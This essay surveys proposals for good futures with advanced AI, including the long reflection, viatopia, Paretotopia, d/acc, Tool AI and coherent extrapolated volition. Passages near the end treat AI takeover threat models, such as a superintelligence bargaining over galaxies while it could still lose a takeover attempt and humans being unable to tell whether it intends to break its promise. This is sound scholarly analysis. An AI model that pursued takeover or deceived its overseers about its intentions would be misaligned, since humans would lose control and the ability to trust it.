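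Amartya Sen's work suggests how someone could rank problems without a picture of an ideal society. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen points out that people can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world. Likewise, campaigners against slavery knew that abolition would make the world more just and didn't first have to agree on what a perfectly just world would be.

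Sen adds that even if people had an ideal, it would not settle such comparisons, because an option that is more similar to the ideal isn't necessarily better. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine.

### Dead ends and distant peaks

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons used Sen's mountain analogy to argue against him. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak need to know which of two smaller peaks lies on the way, and it matters little which of the two is higher. Similarly, a reform can make society more just today but prevent it from becoming much better later.

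Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI. It could give one trusted company permanent control over the most advanced systems, or it could set up international inspections, which would take longer. The first option might be safer this year, but nobody could easily take that control back, so it might rule out every later arrangement in which people share power over these systems.

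Sen's supporters can reply that a proper comparison would include the later options each reform leaves open, and that permanent control by one company would then score badly. This is a good reply, but it requires some idea of which future options are worth keeping, which is less than a full ideal but more than a list of urgent problems.

Gerald Gaus described a dilemma for reformers in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as points on a map, where the height of each point shows how just that society is. If the map has one smooth hill, reformers can keep walking uphill without knowing where the top is. If it has many hills, they may get stuck on a low one. An ideal would help them avoid this, but they can judge societies like their own far better than very different ones. They may therefore have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain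 ideal in another direction.

Suppose a society scores 50 and a nearby reform would raise it to 60. Another path leads to an ideal worth 100, but failure would leave the society at 40. On average, the second path is better only if its chance of success is above one third, since a third of 100 plus two thirds of 40 is 60. If the reformers have overrated their ideal and it is worth only 70, the chance must be above two thirds. Gaus fears that people devoted to a distant ideal will keep giving up real improvements for it, which is the tyranny in the book's title. He prefers an open society in which people with different ideals explore different social arrangements.

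### When progress toward an ideal makes things worse

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) considers an economy that has to meet several conditions at once to reach its best state. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. An economy that meets more of the conditions can be worse off than one that meets fewer.

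A polluting monopoly shows how this can happen. Suppose buyers will take Q units of a product at a price of 10 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 6 worth of harm to the neighbours. In an ideal market, firms would compete and pay for the harm they cause. At the start, neither condition holds.

Welfare, W, is what the product is worth to buyers minus the cost of making it and the harm it does. The first Q units are worth 10Q − Q²/2 to buyers, and cost and harm together come to 8 per unit, so

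W = 10Q − Q²/2 − 8Q = 2Q − Q²/2

Welfare is highest, at 2, when output is 2. The monopolist ignores the neighbours and maximises its profit, 8Q − Q², by producing 4 units. Buyers then gain 8, the firm earns 16 and the neighbours lose 24, so welfare is 0.

Now a regulator breaks up the monopoly. Competing firms push the price down to the production cost of 2, and buyers take 8 units. Buyers gain 32, profits disappear and the neighbours lose 48, so welfare falls to −16. The market looks closer to the ideal, but society is worse off because the monopolist's high price was keeping pollution down.

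The order of reforms matters too:

| | Firms pay nothing for the harm | Firms pay 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Output 4, welfare 0 | Output 1, welfare 1.5 |
| Competition | Output 8, welfare −16 | Output 2, welfare 2 |

If a regulator introduces the charge before competition, welfare rises at each step, from 0 to 1.5 to 2. Reversing the order causes a disaster after the first step. Sen's method handles this case well, because anyone who compares actual results will start with the charge. The theorem is a problem for planners who measure progress by counting the features of the ideal they have put in place.

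If the harm is 5 per unit instead of 6, step-by-step comparison fails as well. Welfare under the monopoly is then 4. Charging the monopolist 5 per unit lowers it to 3.375, and introducing competition alone lowers it to −8, but doing both raises it to 4.5. A reformer who tries one measure at a time and rejects any that makes things worse will stay at 4, which is a small example of Simmons's dead end. Charging only 2 per unit would lead the monopolist to produce the ideal amount, but the reformer would have to give up the principle that firms pay for all the harm they do.

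AI policy could have the same structure. An ideal market may include both competition between developers and liability for harm. But if competition comes before liability, it could intensify a race in which developers don't pay for the harm they cause.

### Ord's three stages

Planners who can't trust a distant ideal, but also don't want to get stuck in a society that is only better than the nearby alternatives, might aim for a stage from which they can better judge where to go next. Ord's strategy in *The Precipice* (2020) has this form. Humanity would first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection on what future it wants, and only then try to achieve its potential.

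*What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) collects Ord's main statements about the first stage, in which existential risk "is low and stays low". To reach it, people must deal with the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards against later ones. Ord compares this to putting out the latest fire and then making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

A low risk is not enough if it never falls. At 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

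(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The chance stays above 90 percent however many centuries pass, because the risks from all those centuries add up to only 10 percentage points. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its level each century, the chance would be about 37 percent. Ord thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, since a good institution for managing risk protects later centuries too, and humanity may eventually run out of new dangerous technologies to invent.

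MichaelA adds that the risk could also stay constant if it were tiny. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

### The long reflection

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early explanations of the second stage. MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years what is actually of value. He argued that past thinkers made terrible moral errors, with even Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defending slavery. People today probably make errors just as bad, and they should find them before spreading across the galaxy. A person would spend at least a few minutes choosing a career, and tens of thousands of years is a similar share of the life of a civilisation that may last billions of years.

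MacAskill wanted this society to commit to as little as possible. It would improve things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as empathy, knowledge and cooperation. AI systems could offer arguments or even create new moral experiences for people to learn from, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill said that telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off other options.

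In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objects that the word "reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as if humans only lacked time to think. Dai believes that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate, so more thinking by the same minds might not help. Dai hopes that humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long period, and could make more if nobody gains the power to derail it.

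In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord largely agreed and described the two proposals as parts of the same thing. Ord is more optimistic because moral thinking advanced over the past 3,000 years even though few people were free to take part, and would ideally give the process thousands of years. Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of its possible future.

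Ord also said that the long reflection was meant to happen before superintelligence, and believed that MacAskill had meant the same. But in early interviews, MacAskill described a society with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and an economy run by AI. The difference matters for strategy because Ord's version would require the world to hold off on superintelligence for thousands of years, while AI companies are trying to build it as soon as they can.

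### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia (from words meaning "by way of this place"), an intermediate stage from which society could find its own way to a near-best future. People can often recognise a good stopping point without knowing their destination, just as lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill describes such a state using Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would be useful to a society whatever future its members were aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list in the Forethought essay contains material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

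A rich and safe society could still head in the wrong direction, so MacAskill adds conditions that would help it choose a better one. Many different futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Public debate should favour better arguments over time, and decision-making should help people get as much as possible of what they value. These structures should also be hard to overturn.

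The essay promised a more concrete account in later instalments. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a dozen further publications between then and late April 2026, none with "viatopia" in its title. Several deal with parts of the problem, such as world government, an international AGI project and the character of AI systems.

The main open questions in MacAskill's interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, are who should hold power, how widely they should share it, and when and how society should make its major decisions. MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions rather than an outcome, and left room for experiments.

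One reader of the essay asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices from aiming for protopia, since people who fix urgent problems also want wealth, knowledge and safety. The best example is probably a choice like the earlier one about AI control. If a company offered to cure most diseases five years sooner in return for permanent control of advanced AI, a planner who looked only at the worst current problem might accept. A planner aiming for viatopia would have a strong reason to refuse, because the deal would let one company decide which futures remain possible.

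In many other cases, viatopia gives less guidance. Faster AI development might bring abundance sooner but also raise the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's list includes both abundance and low risk of catastrophe but doesn't weight them, so planners would still have to rank them. The goods are also not fully neutral. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods suit some ways of life better than others, and a community that values simplicity and isolation may likewise see little benefit in great wealth and powerful technology. Viatopia therefore still requires some agreement, though less than a utopia does.

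One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought the idea that "we" might reach a useful consensus was itself utopian, since most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion. Another feared that there would not be enough public will to slow down before irreversible changes begin. MacAskill's essay explains what to aim for but doesn't answer these doubts.

### Can a society become safe first?

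In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that Ord's stages are in an impossible order. To remove the risk of nuclear war, countries might need a world government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. To reflect well, people might first need to enhance their own minds. But the long reflection is supposed to answer questions like whether to create a world government or alter human nature, so people would have made some of the most important choices before they were safe enough to start reflecting.

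Felix Stocker also doubts that a long reflection would last. If the first group to settle the galaxy could keep what it took, each group would have a reason to leave early. The more likely someone was to leave, the less the others would gain by waiting. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and creating them would be another momentous choice made in advance. The argument holds only if moving first brings a large and lasting advantage. If others could detect and stop an early departure, waiting might make sense for everyone, but they would still need some authority to stop it.

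Stocker considers avoiding the problem by making the reflection very short. On one estimate, a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second, while all the humans who ever lived performed about 10³⁶ in total. If moral philosophy were just computation, such a machine could do a human history's worth of it in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to decide to build the machine, and it isn't clear that moral philosophy is just computation. Stocker suspects that great works owe their strengths as well as their flaws to when and where they were written.

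Dai argues that even a society that had dealt with every external danger could persuade itself to make a terrible mistake, or become overconfident and stop reflecting too soon. Dai therefore thinks people can achieve existential security only once their self-correction is mostly complete.

Ord accepted in reply to Dai that removing all traps first and reflecting second is a simplification, but said the order is still roughly right because people should deal with immediate dangers before settling down to think. Ord expects the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

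That reply makes the proposal more believable but more complicated. Reflection would have to begin now, alongside the work on safety, and people would have to make some lasting choices before they felt ready. They could still prefer the safety measures that are easiest to undo. An inspection treaty that expires after 20 years leaves more options open than a world government does, even if it gives somewhat less protection.

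Two of viatopia's own goals conflict in a similar way, because the safest distribution of power may not be the best one for reflection. If ten actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the risk of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6 percent. With one actor, it would be 1 percent. For this reason, some people who worry about existential risk want very few actors in control.

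MacAskill disagrees, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, and the people who have gained total power in the past include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. A supreme ruler also stops hearing the disagreement that would improve their ideas. As a compromise, MacAskill proposes a coalition of democracies that builds advanced AI together. Suppose each of five democracies has a 20 percent chance of turning authoritarian. If these chances were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03 percent. They would not be fully independent, since political movements spread across borders, but the coalition would still be safer than any one of its members.

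### Who decides when reflection ends?

Any society that postpones its biggest choices risks making them too early and acting on bad values, as Dai fears, or never making them at all.

Waiting to commit to a plan for the future makes sense when the better odds of choosing a good one outweigh the risk of losing control in the meantime. Suppose people have a 30 percent chance of choosing a good plan today and would have a 60 percent chance after a long reflection. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of losing control before they choose, for instance through a war or an AI takeover, is below 50 percent. As people learn more, each further century of thought improves the odds less, and eventually even a small risk outweighs the gain. In principle, this gives a rule for when to stop reflecting, but it leaves open who should estimate the numbers, and people who hold power during the reflection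 may have an interest in finding that more time is needed.

Ord would give the reflection no formal structure, partly because trying to create one could make getting stuck more likely. The philosophical progress of the past 3,000 years happened without official procedures. People would delay a dangerous technology until they could show that its risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version, and would then adopt it if it seemed worthwhile. The reflection would therefore have no single end date. But someone would still have to judge each technology, and others would have to accept the result, so this divides the question into many smaller ones without removing it.

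Stocker points out that a delay of 10,000 years would also span about 500 generations, most of whom would give up benefits for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from people today. Ord's version requires a smaller sacrifice than Stocker assumes, because it would allow narrower, less risky tools, such as theorem-proving programs, and presumably many of their benefits. People who are ill today and might be cured sooner by superintelligence would still have a fair complaint.

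### Can keeping options open close them?

The economist Robin Hanson made the most sweeping attack in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), a response to proposals for a reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to millions of years. The main passages appear in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hanson argues that many small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger global control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would then grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, and a regime meant to keep the future open might last forever.

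Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. MacAskill's early talk of a society that would "just" engage in research for 10,000 years makes Hanson's reading understandable. But the narrower proposal is better, and it doesn't require control over every small choice.

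Part of Hanson's objection still holds. If ordinary life goes on, values and institutions will keep changing in ways nobody planned, and after 1,000 years people may no longer want what today's planners hoped to protect. Ord can accept this, since moral progress also requires values to change. The aim would then be to avoid the few steps that no later generation could reverse, while accepting that much else will be lost.

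One commenter in the thread argued that humans seem well adapted to a static society because they lived in one for most of history. Another argued that even a permanent long reflection would be better than destruction by AI. That is a reason to prefer the long reflection to extinction, but it doesn't show that those are the only choices.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a society with little growth or competition might become worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world suffer for it in war and trade. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or help people win political fights. If the economy stopped growing, one person's gain would be another's loss, and people would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. The essay recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space, rather than beforehand.

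The essay admits that a ban on growth may not be part of the proposal. Its evidence is mostly examples, such as Japan's long isolation and the spread of political fashions in universities. Competition also rewards convenient errors, as when slave owners profited from believing that slavery was right. The worry is still a reason to allow ordinary growth during a long reflection, but it is a weaker reason to settle space early. A civilisation could learn from trade and experiment on Earth without making claims on distant stars that later generations might be unable to undo.

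The same concern applies to viatopia. Its structures must be stable enough to resist being overturned, but that stability could also make their flaws harder to fix. MacAskill's comparison with the Constitutional Convention is helpful, since a process that people can amend is less dangerous than a permanent outcome. But such a process is still a kind of lock-in, because the rules about who may vote and how to change the constitution affect which later choices can win.

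One newsletter reader suggested viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer to how it should live. This avoids moving from a good intermediate state to a final one that only seems excellent. But it also makes the openness of an intermediate stage a permanent ideal, and would rule out any good future that requires a lasting commitment.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, also argues that keeping options open is valuable only if careful and compassionate people are in a position to use them. If they are, they will probably avoid the worst futures anyway. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people have control. Preserving humanity so that later generations can decide is therefore not enough, and planners also need to prevent accidents that would leave those generations unable to decide.

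### Would well-regulated markets be enough?

In his essay, MacAskill warns against accepting whatever emerges from markets and geopolitics. One reader replied that markets may be the best route to viatopia, with governments preventing any one superintelligence from dominating, taxing activities that harm others, and otherwise letting the future emerge from people's choices. This approach is attractive because it uses existing institutions and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a good future looks like.

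The reader appealed to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, and another reader objected that these prove less than people often think. Under the first theorem, a competitive market without market failures reaches a state in which nobody can become better off unless someone else becomes worse off. A world in which one person owns nearly everything and 8 billion people live in misery can meet that standard. Under the second theorem, markets can reach any such state, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way, so a fair outcome may depend mostly on the redistribution. The first reader agreed that redistribution was essential, but still saw markets with taxes and transfers as a better starting point than a new set of institutions.

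That seems reasonable as a starting point, but the example of the polluting monopoly shows why it may be hard to carry out. Competition without a charge for harm lowered welfare from 0 to −16, so governments would have to correct several failures in a workable order. They would have to do this while AI changed the economy faster than they could write laws, and while companies resisted with systems that might be more capable than the regulators. Markets could be part of viatopia, but only in a society that can still tax, restrain and overrule its most powerful companies.

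## What good futures with advanced AI have been proposed?

Viatopia leaves the final destination open by design. Other writers have said more about how people and advanced AI might live together, and what would keep that world from going wrong. Besides way stations such as viatopia, Norman's survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, covers four clusters of proposals, based on abundance, a right to leave, AI that works out what people would want, and a bargain between humans and AI systems. Norman thinks planners can combine these, and adds some narrower visions, such as a future in which AI remains a tool.

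The difference between a destination and a generator matters most when events don't go to plan. Someone who aims for a destination succeeds only by reaching it, and may be willing to give up other options to get there. Someone who relies on a generator can accept a world nobody foresaw as long as people can still change its course, so they see closing off options as a failure in itself.

### Paretotopia

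The engineer Eric Drexler hopes that AI will make cooperation more profitable than conflict. He calls this vision "Paretotopia", combining utopia with the economist's idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to effective altruists, Drexler (2018) imagined automation multiplying the world's resources a thousandfold. Poverty would disappear even if the ranking of rich and poor stayed the same, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having orbital spacecraft.

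A small example shows how this could keep the peace. Suppose two countries own 1 unit of resources each, and AI is about to multiply the total. They can share the result equally, or one can try to grab 90 percent of it. If the attempt fails, the fighting destroys the new wealth and leaves both with what they have today. Suppose also, as Drexler does, that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same.

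With 50 percent growth, the total rises from 2 units to 3. Sharing gives each country 1.5 units, a gain of 0.58 doublings. A successful grab yields 2.7 units, a gain of 1.43 doublings, and leaves the other country with 0.3, far less than it has now. If p is the chance of failure, the expected gain from grabbing is (1 − p) × 1.43 doublings, which is more than the gain from sharing whenever p is below 59 percent.

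With thousandfold growth, sharing gives each country 1,000 units, or 9.97 doublings. A successful grab yields 1,800 units, or 10.81 doublings, and even the loser ends up 200 times richer than today. Grabbing is now worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 8 percent. A successful grab gains 0.85 doublings over sharing in both cases, but the country attempting it has much more to lose in the second.

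The argument depends on what the countries want:

| What the country values | Grabbing pays if the chance of failure is below (50% growth) | The same with thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, with every doubling worth the same | 59% | 8% |
| Resources, with every unit worth the same | 71% | 44% |
| Its share of the total | 100% | 100% |

An actor in the second row wants everything it can get. An example is an AI system that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into one kind of object. Such an actor would still accept a 44 percent chance of disaster, and further growth would hardly change that. An actor in the third row cares only about status. It owns half the total whether it shares or loses the fight, so a failed grab leaves it no worse off.

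In an essay with the same title as the talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler accepts that the pursuit of status limits the argument, though universally high living standards might soften it. He also calls the desire for power over others "problematic". Status may matter more once people are rich. Laine and Hinder observe that contests for status seem to become especially fierce where people's other needs are met, as in upper-class Manhattan.

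Paretotopia is a generator, and it mainly addresses the threat of war over resources. It does not specify who should get what, and countries that start with a large lead might make it permanent. Some prizes, such as a holy site that two religions claim, cannot grow. Norman's biggest worry is a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives, when countries can still gain a lasting advantage and don't yet trust the promised wealth.

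Drexler proposes preparing agreements early. Experts from rival countries would hold informal talks to work out policies acceptable to groups as different as the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and the rural poor. Governments would then have a better plan ready when AI gave them "a hard shove" and discredited their old assumptions. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that the talks will finish before the shove comes and that governments will still have time to change course afterward.

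### A right to leave

The political philosopher Robert Nozick did not think one society could be best for everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked, including very strict ones, but could not force anyone to join or stay. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) reconsiders this framework for a world with AGI, and Norman puts it at the centre of what the survey calls liberal pluralism.

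In a pluralist world, a religious community that shuns technology might exist alongside a city of digital minds. The right to leave keeps both tolerable, because a community that treats its members badly will lose them. Pluralists worry most about domination, whether by a dictator, a majority or a superintelligence that is sure it has found the correct values. Unlike supporters of viatopia, they might keep this arrangement forever, because they object to domination itself and not only to the risk of choosing badly.

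Pluralism needs somebody to protect people who want to leave their communities, though, and nobody can be free to leave that protector's authority. States already play this role, so the problem doesn't rule out pluralism in principle. But after AGI, the protector might have to overrule systems far more capable than itself, and a protector strong enough to do that could become a dictator. In Paretotopia, countries keep the peace because they benefit from it, but pluralism gives a powerful community no comparable incentive to let its members leave.

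Digital minds make the right to leave harder to define. A community could design minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To prevent this, the protector would have to control what kinds of minds people may create. That would give a great deal of power to a system meant to leave communities alone. Even without coercion, the communities that grow fastest or spread their ideas best might slowly replace the others.

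### Defensive acceleration

Pluralism also requires that no single reckless community can destroy the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance per century of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If better defences cut each community's chance to 0.001 percent, the overall chance falls to about 1 percent.

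Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and to favour those that spread power. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that liberal and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he argues, people either fight until the strongest side rules or accept a protector who never gives up power.

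Buterin illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis stopped the previous two outbreaks immediately, but this one spreads. Software updates let people's pocket air testers recognise the new virus, and any modern medical facility will soon be able to make a vaccine from publicly available instructions. Most people do very little. About 60 percent wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

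The story depends on several partial defences working together. In an example with invented numbers, each infected person would normally infect four others, and air filters halve that to two. If masks and isolation then prevent 60 percent of the remaining infections, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones and the disease dies out. Without the filters, the same masks and isolation would leave 1.6 new infections per case, and the outbreak would keep growing.

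Buterin argues that technology should be decentralised, favour defence and keep advancing, and he explains what goes wrong without each of these. Decentralised technology that doesn't favour defence leaves everyone exposed to attack. Centrally controlled defence fails when the centre is the source of the danger, and Buterin cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid was airborne. Slowing all technology down gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

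The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that people could build these defences over 50 years, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He proposes making people legally liable for the damage their AI does and, if that isn't enough, being ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week. That might give people valuable time, but it would also let three central bodies shut down most of the world's AI, which is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of decentralisation.

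Defences against known dangers may not stop a superintelligence. Buterin has argued that bioweapons, hacking and persuasion are each far from certain to let a hostile AI defeat humanity. In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to examining the methods one by one, since a superintelligence would probably find a better one. Defensive acceleration is therefore most convincing against pandemics, cyberattacks and human tyrants. For superintelligence itself, Buterin hopes that in the long term people will gradually merge with their machines, for example through brain-computer interfaces, until the superintelligence is partly human.

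### AI that stays a tool

Other writers would avoid building that kind of system, at least for now. In his online essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tool AI lacks at least one of these. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous.

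The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, developed a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway, based on the premise that powerful, controllable systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it and a companion scenario about d/acc after interviewing experts. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* gives both pathways a 2035 horizon and presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. The institute also turned key milestones into public forecasting questions so outsiders could judge how likely each step is.

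Most visions leave the benefits vague, but Aguirre goes through them in "Engineering the future", a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Medicine already has talented researchers who could work faster with better tools. Some cures would arrive later than they might with AGI, which Aguirre admits is "a real cost". But humanity could still build AGI once somebody had shown how to do it safely, while a disaster would be permanent.

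To keep people in charge, Aguirre proposes that they make the important decisions themselves and that any system acting alone come with a guarantee, meaning a failure probability and a good reason to believe it. The probability matters because companies run many copies of each system. If one copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of exceeding its limits, 10,000 copies will together do so three or four times a year on average. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide much stronger guarantees, such as that a human can always switch a system off.

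Tool AI addresses the threat of humans losing control, but it does much less to stop people from using AI to harm others. Criminals could use tools to design chemical weapons or impersonate their victims, and companies could make products that are even better at holding people's attention. Many workers would still lose their jobs. Aguirre wants strict limits on the public release of powerful models because users can remove the safeguards. These limits make Tool AI harder to combine with d/acc, because they give more power to those who run the models.

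The proposal's greatest difficulty is that agents are more useful than tools. A self-driving car, for example, does more for its passenger than a map program that only gives directions. Gwern Branwen made the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), and events have supported it. AI companies such as OpenAI now sell agents and rely on them in their own research. Tools are also easy to turn into agents, because anyone can connect a system that writes plans to a program that carries them out. A tool-only future would therefore need laws that competing countries enforce together, and the pressure to break those laws would grow as agents became more valuable.

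### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act only where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose with full information. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he wants to become a person without hatred. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

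Extrapolating the wishes of all humanity is far less certain, so the AI would keep track of three problems. Spread means the AI can't predict what a person would want. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. In judging agreement, the AI would consider how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent.

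The AI would need much more agreement to act than to hold back. If it predicted that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely and visibly instead of guessing.

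Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to ask humanity what should come next, though people often mistake it for a description of the final outcome. The answer could be a different AI, a constitution or no superintelligence at all. The original essay went out of date within two days, when Yudkowsky noticed that its rules about agreement might make the starting procedure too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to remove the need for compromise. He decided that the rules belonged instead in a society that people might later choose to live in.

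This design addresses a risk that remains even if engineers can make AI do exactly what they intend. They might give it their own moral errors and impose those errors on everyone forever. Yudkowsky thought every other proposal at the time offered no way out if that happened. But the design depends on first solving the technical problem of making AI do what engineers intend, which Yudkowsky considered harder than choosing a goal. Someone must also decide whether the wishes of animals and digital minds count.

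Even if the technology worked, people would have trouble telling a correct extrapolation from a wrong one. The more an AI improves on current opinion, the stranger its conclusions may seem, and a badly designed AI could produce strange conclusions too. Yudkowsky's safeguards include a "Last Judge" who could veto the result. The judge would catch an obviously horrible outcome, but would probably miss a subtle error in the extrapolation.

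In decentralised versions, each person has an AI that extrapolates their wishes and bargains with other people's AIs, so no single process decides for everyone. But a personal AI might shape its owner's wishes while claiming to represent them, and Norman adds that a society of such agents might miss errors that everybody shares. Norman also mentions a proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike to settle disagreements through simulated democratic deliberation.

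The seriousness of that second problem depends on how far the AI's conclusions are from its owner's current views. In a society that accepted slavery, an AI that followed only conclusions its owner would readily accept might never question slavery. An AI that looked further ahead might question it, but its owner could reasonably complain that the AI was acting for a stranger.

### A bargain for part of the universe

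The clearest example of a destination is a bargain in which humans would permanently accept a limited part of the universe and AI systems would take the rest. This addresses the threat of extinction by a superintelligence that doesn't share human values. The stronger side would need a reason to keep its word, but the two sides wouldn't have to agree on values.

The reason could be that humans still have some power. Suppose an AI system values every galaxy equally and has a 99 percent chance of winning if it tries to take over, but would get nothing if it lost. Then it should be willing to give up as much as 1 percent of the universe to avoid the fight. One percent of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect is 200 million, so even a weak bargaining position might secure an enormous future. But once the AI is certain to win, it should offer nothing. Humans would have to make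 the deal while the AI could still lose, and something would have to make it keep to the deal afterwards.

Norman's survey includes several possible good futures. An AI that expects to deal with other powerful civilisations might want a record of keeping its promises. It might also spare humans because of its beliefs about how other superintelligences reason, although that depends on disputed theories of rational choice. Or it might simply care about humans a little.

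All of these require people to know what an AI really intends, and Norman sees a dilemma in that. If they can't tell, they have no reason to trust its promise. If they can, they could probably also build an AI that shares their values, so they wouldn't need the bargain. The second half is weaker, because detecting a lie may be easier than creating good values. But people who can detect lies would still have to decide what to do with a powerful AI that admitted it would break the deal.

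As with Paretotopia, how good it would be for humanity to get 1 percent of the universe depends on how much value extra resources add. That share contains 200 million galaxies, more than enough for people who want long, happy lives among friends. But if value grows in proportion to resources, the bargain gives up 99 percent of the possible value unless the AI systems also create something good.

A proposal called Stratified Utopia aims to settle disputes among humans by dividing resources according to their distance from Earth. People with everyday attachments care mostly about Earth and the near future, while some utilitarians care mostly about the vast resources elsewhere. If the first group got the nearby regions and the second got the distant ones, each might get about 99 percent of what it wanted.

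### How beliefs decide between visions

People who seem to disagree about which future is best often disagree about facts. According to Norman, their preferences depend on which threat from AI they fear most, whether they expect attack or defence to be easier, and whether they think there is a moral truth that a capable enough thinker could find.

Pluralism supported by defensive technology suits a planner who fears permanent tyranny more than terrorism, expects defence to be easier than attack, and doubts that anyone could discover the correct values. If the planner learned that anyone with a good open model would soon be able to create a deadly virus, misuse would become the main fear. AI tools under restricted access would then look better, even though they concentrate power.

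If the planner instead comes to think that attack will always be easier than defence, even between star systems, separate communities no longer look stable. A single authority may then seem the only way to keep the peace, and the planner would support it as the least bad option. A bargain might also look better if both sides could be held to it.

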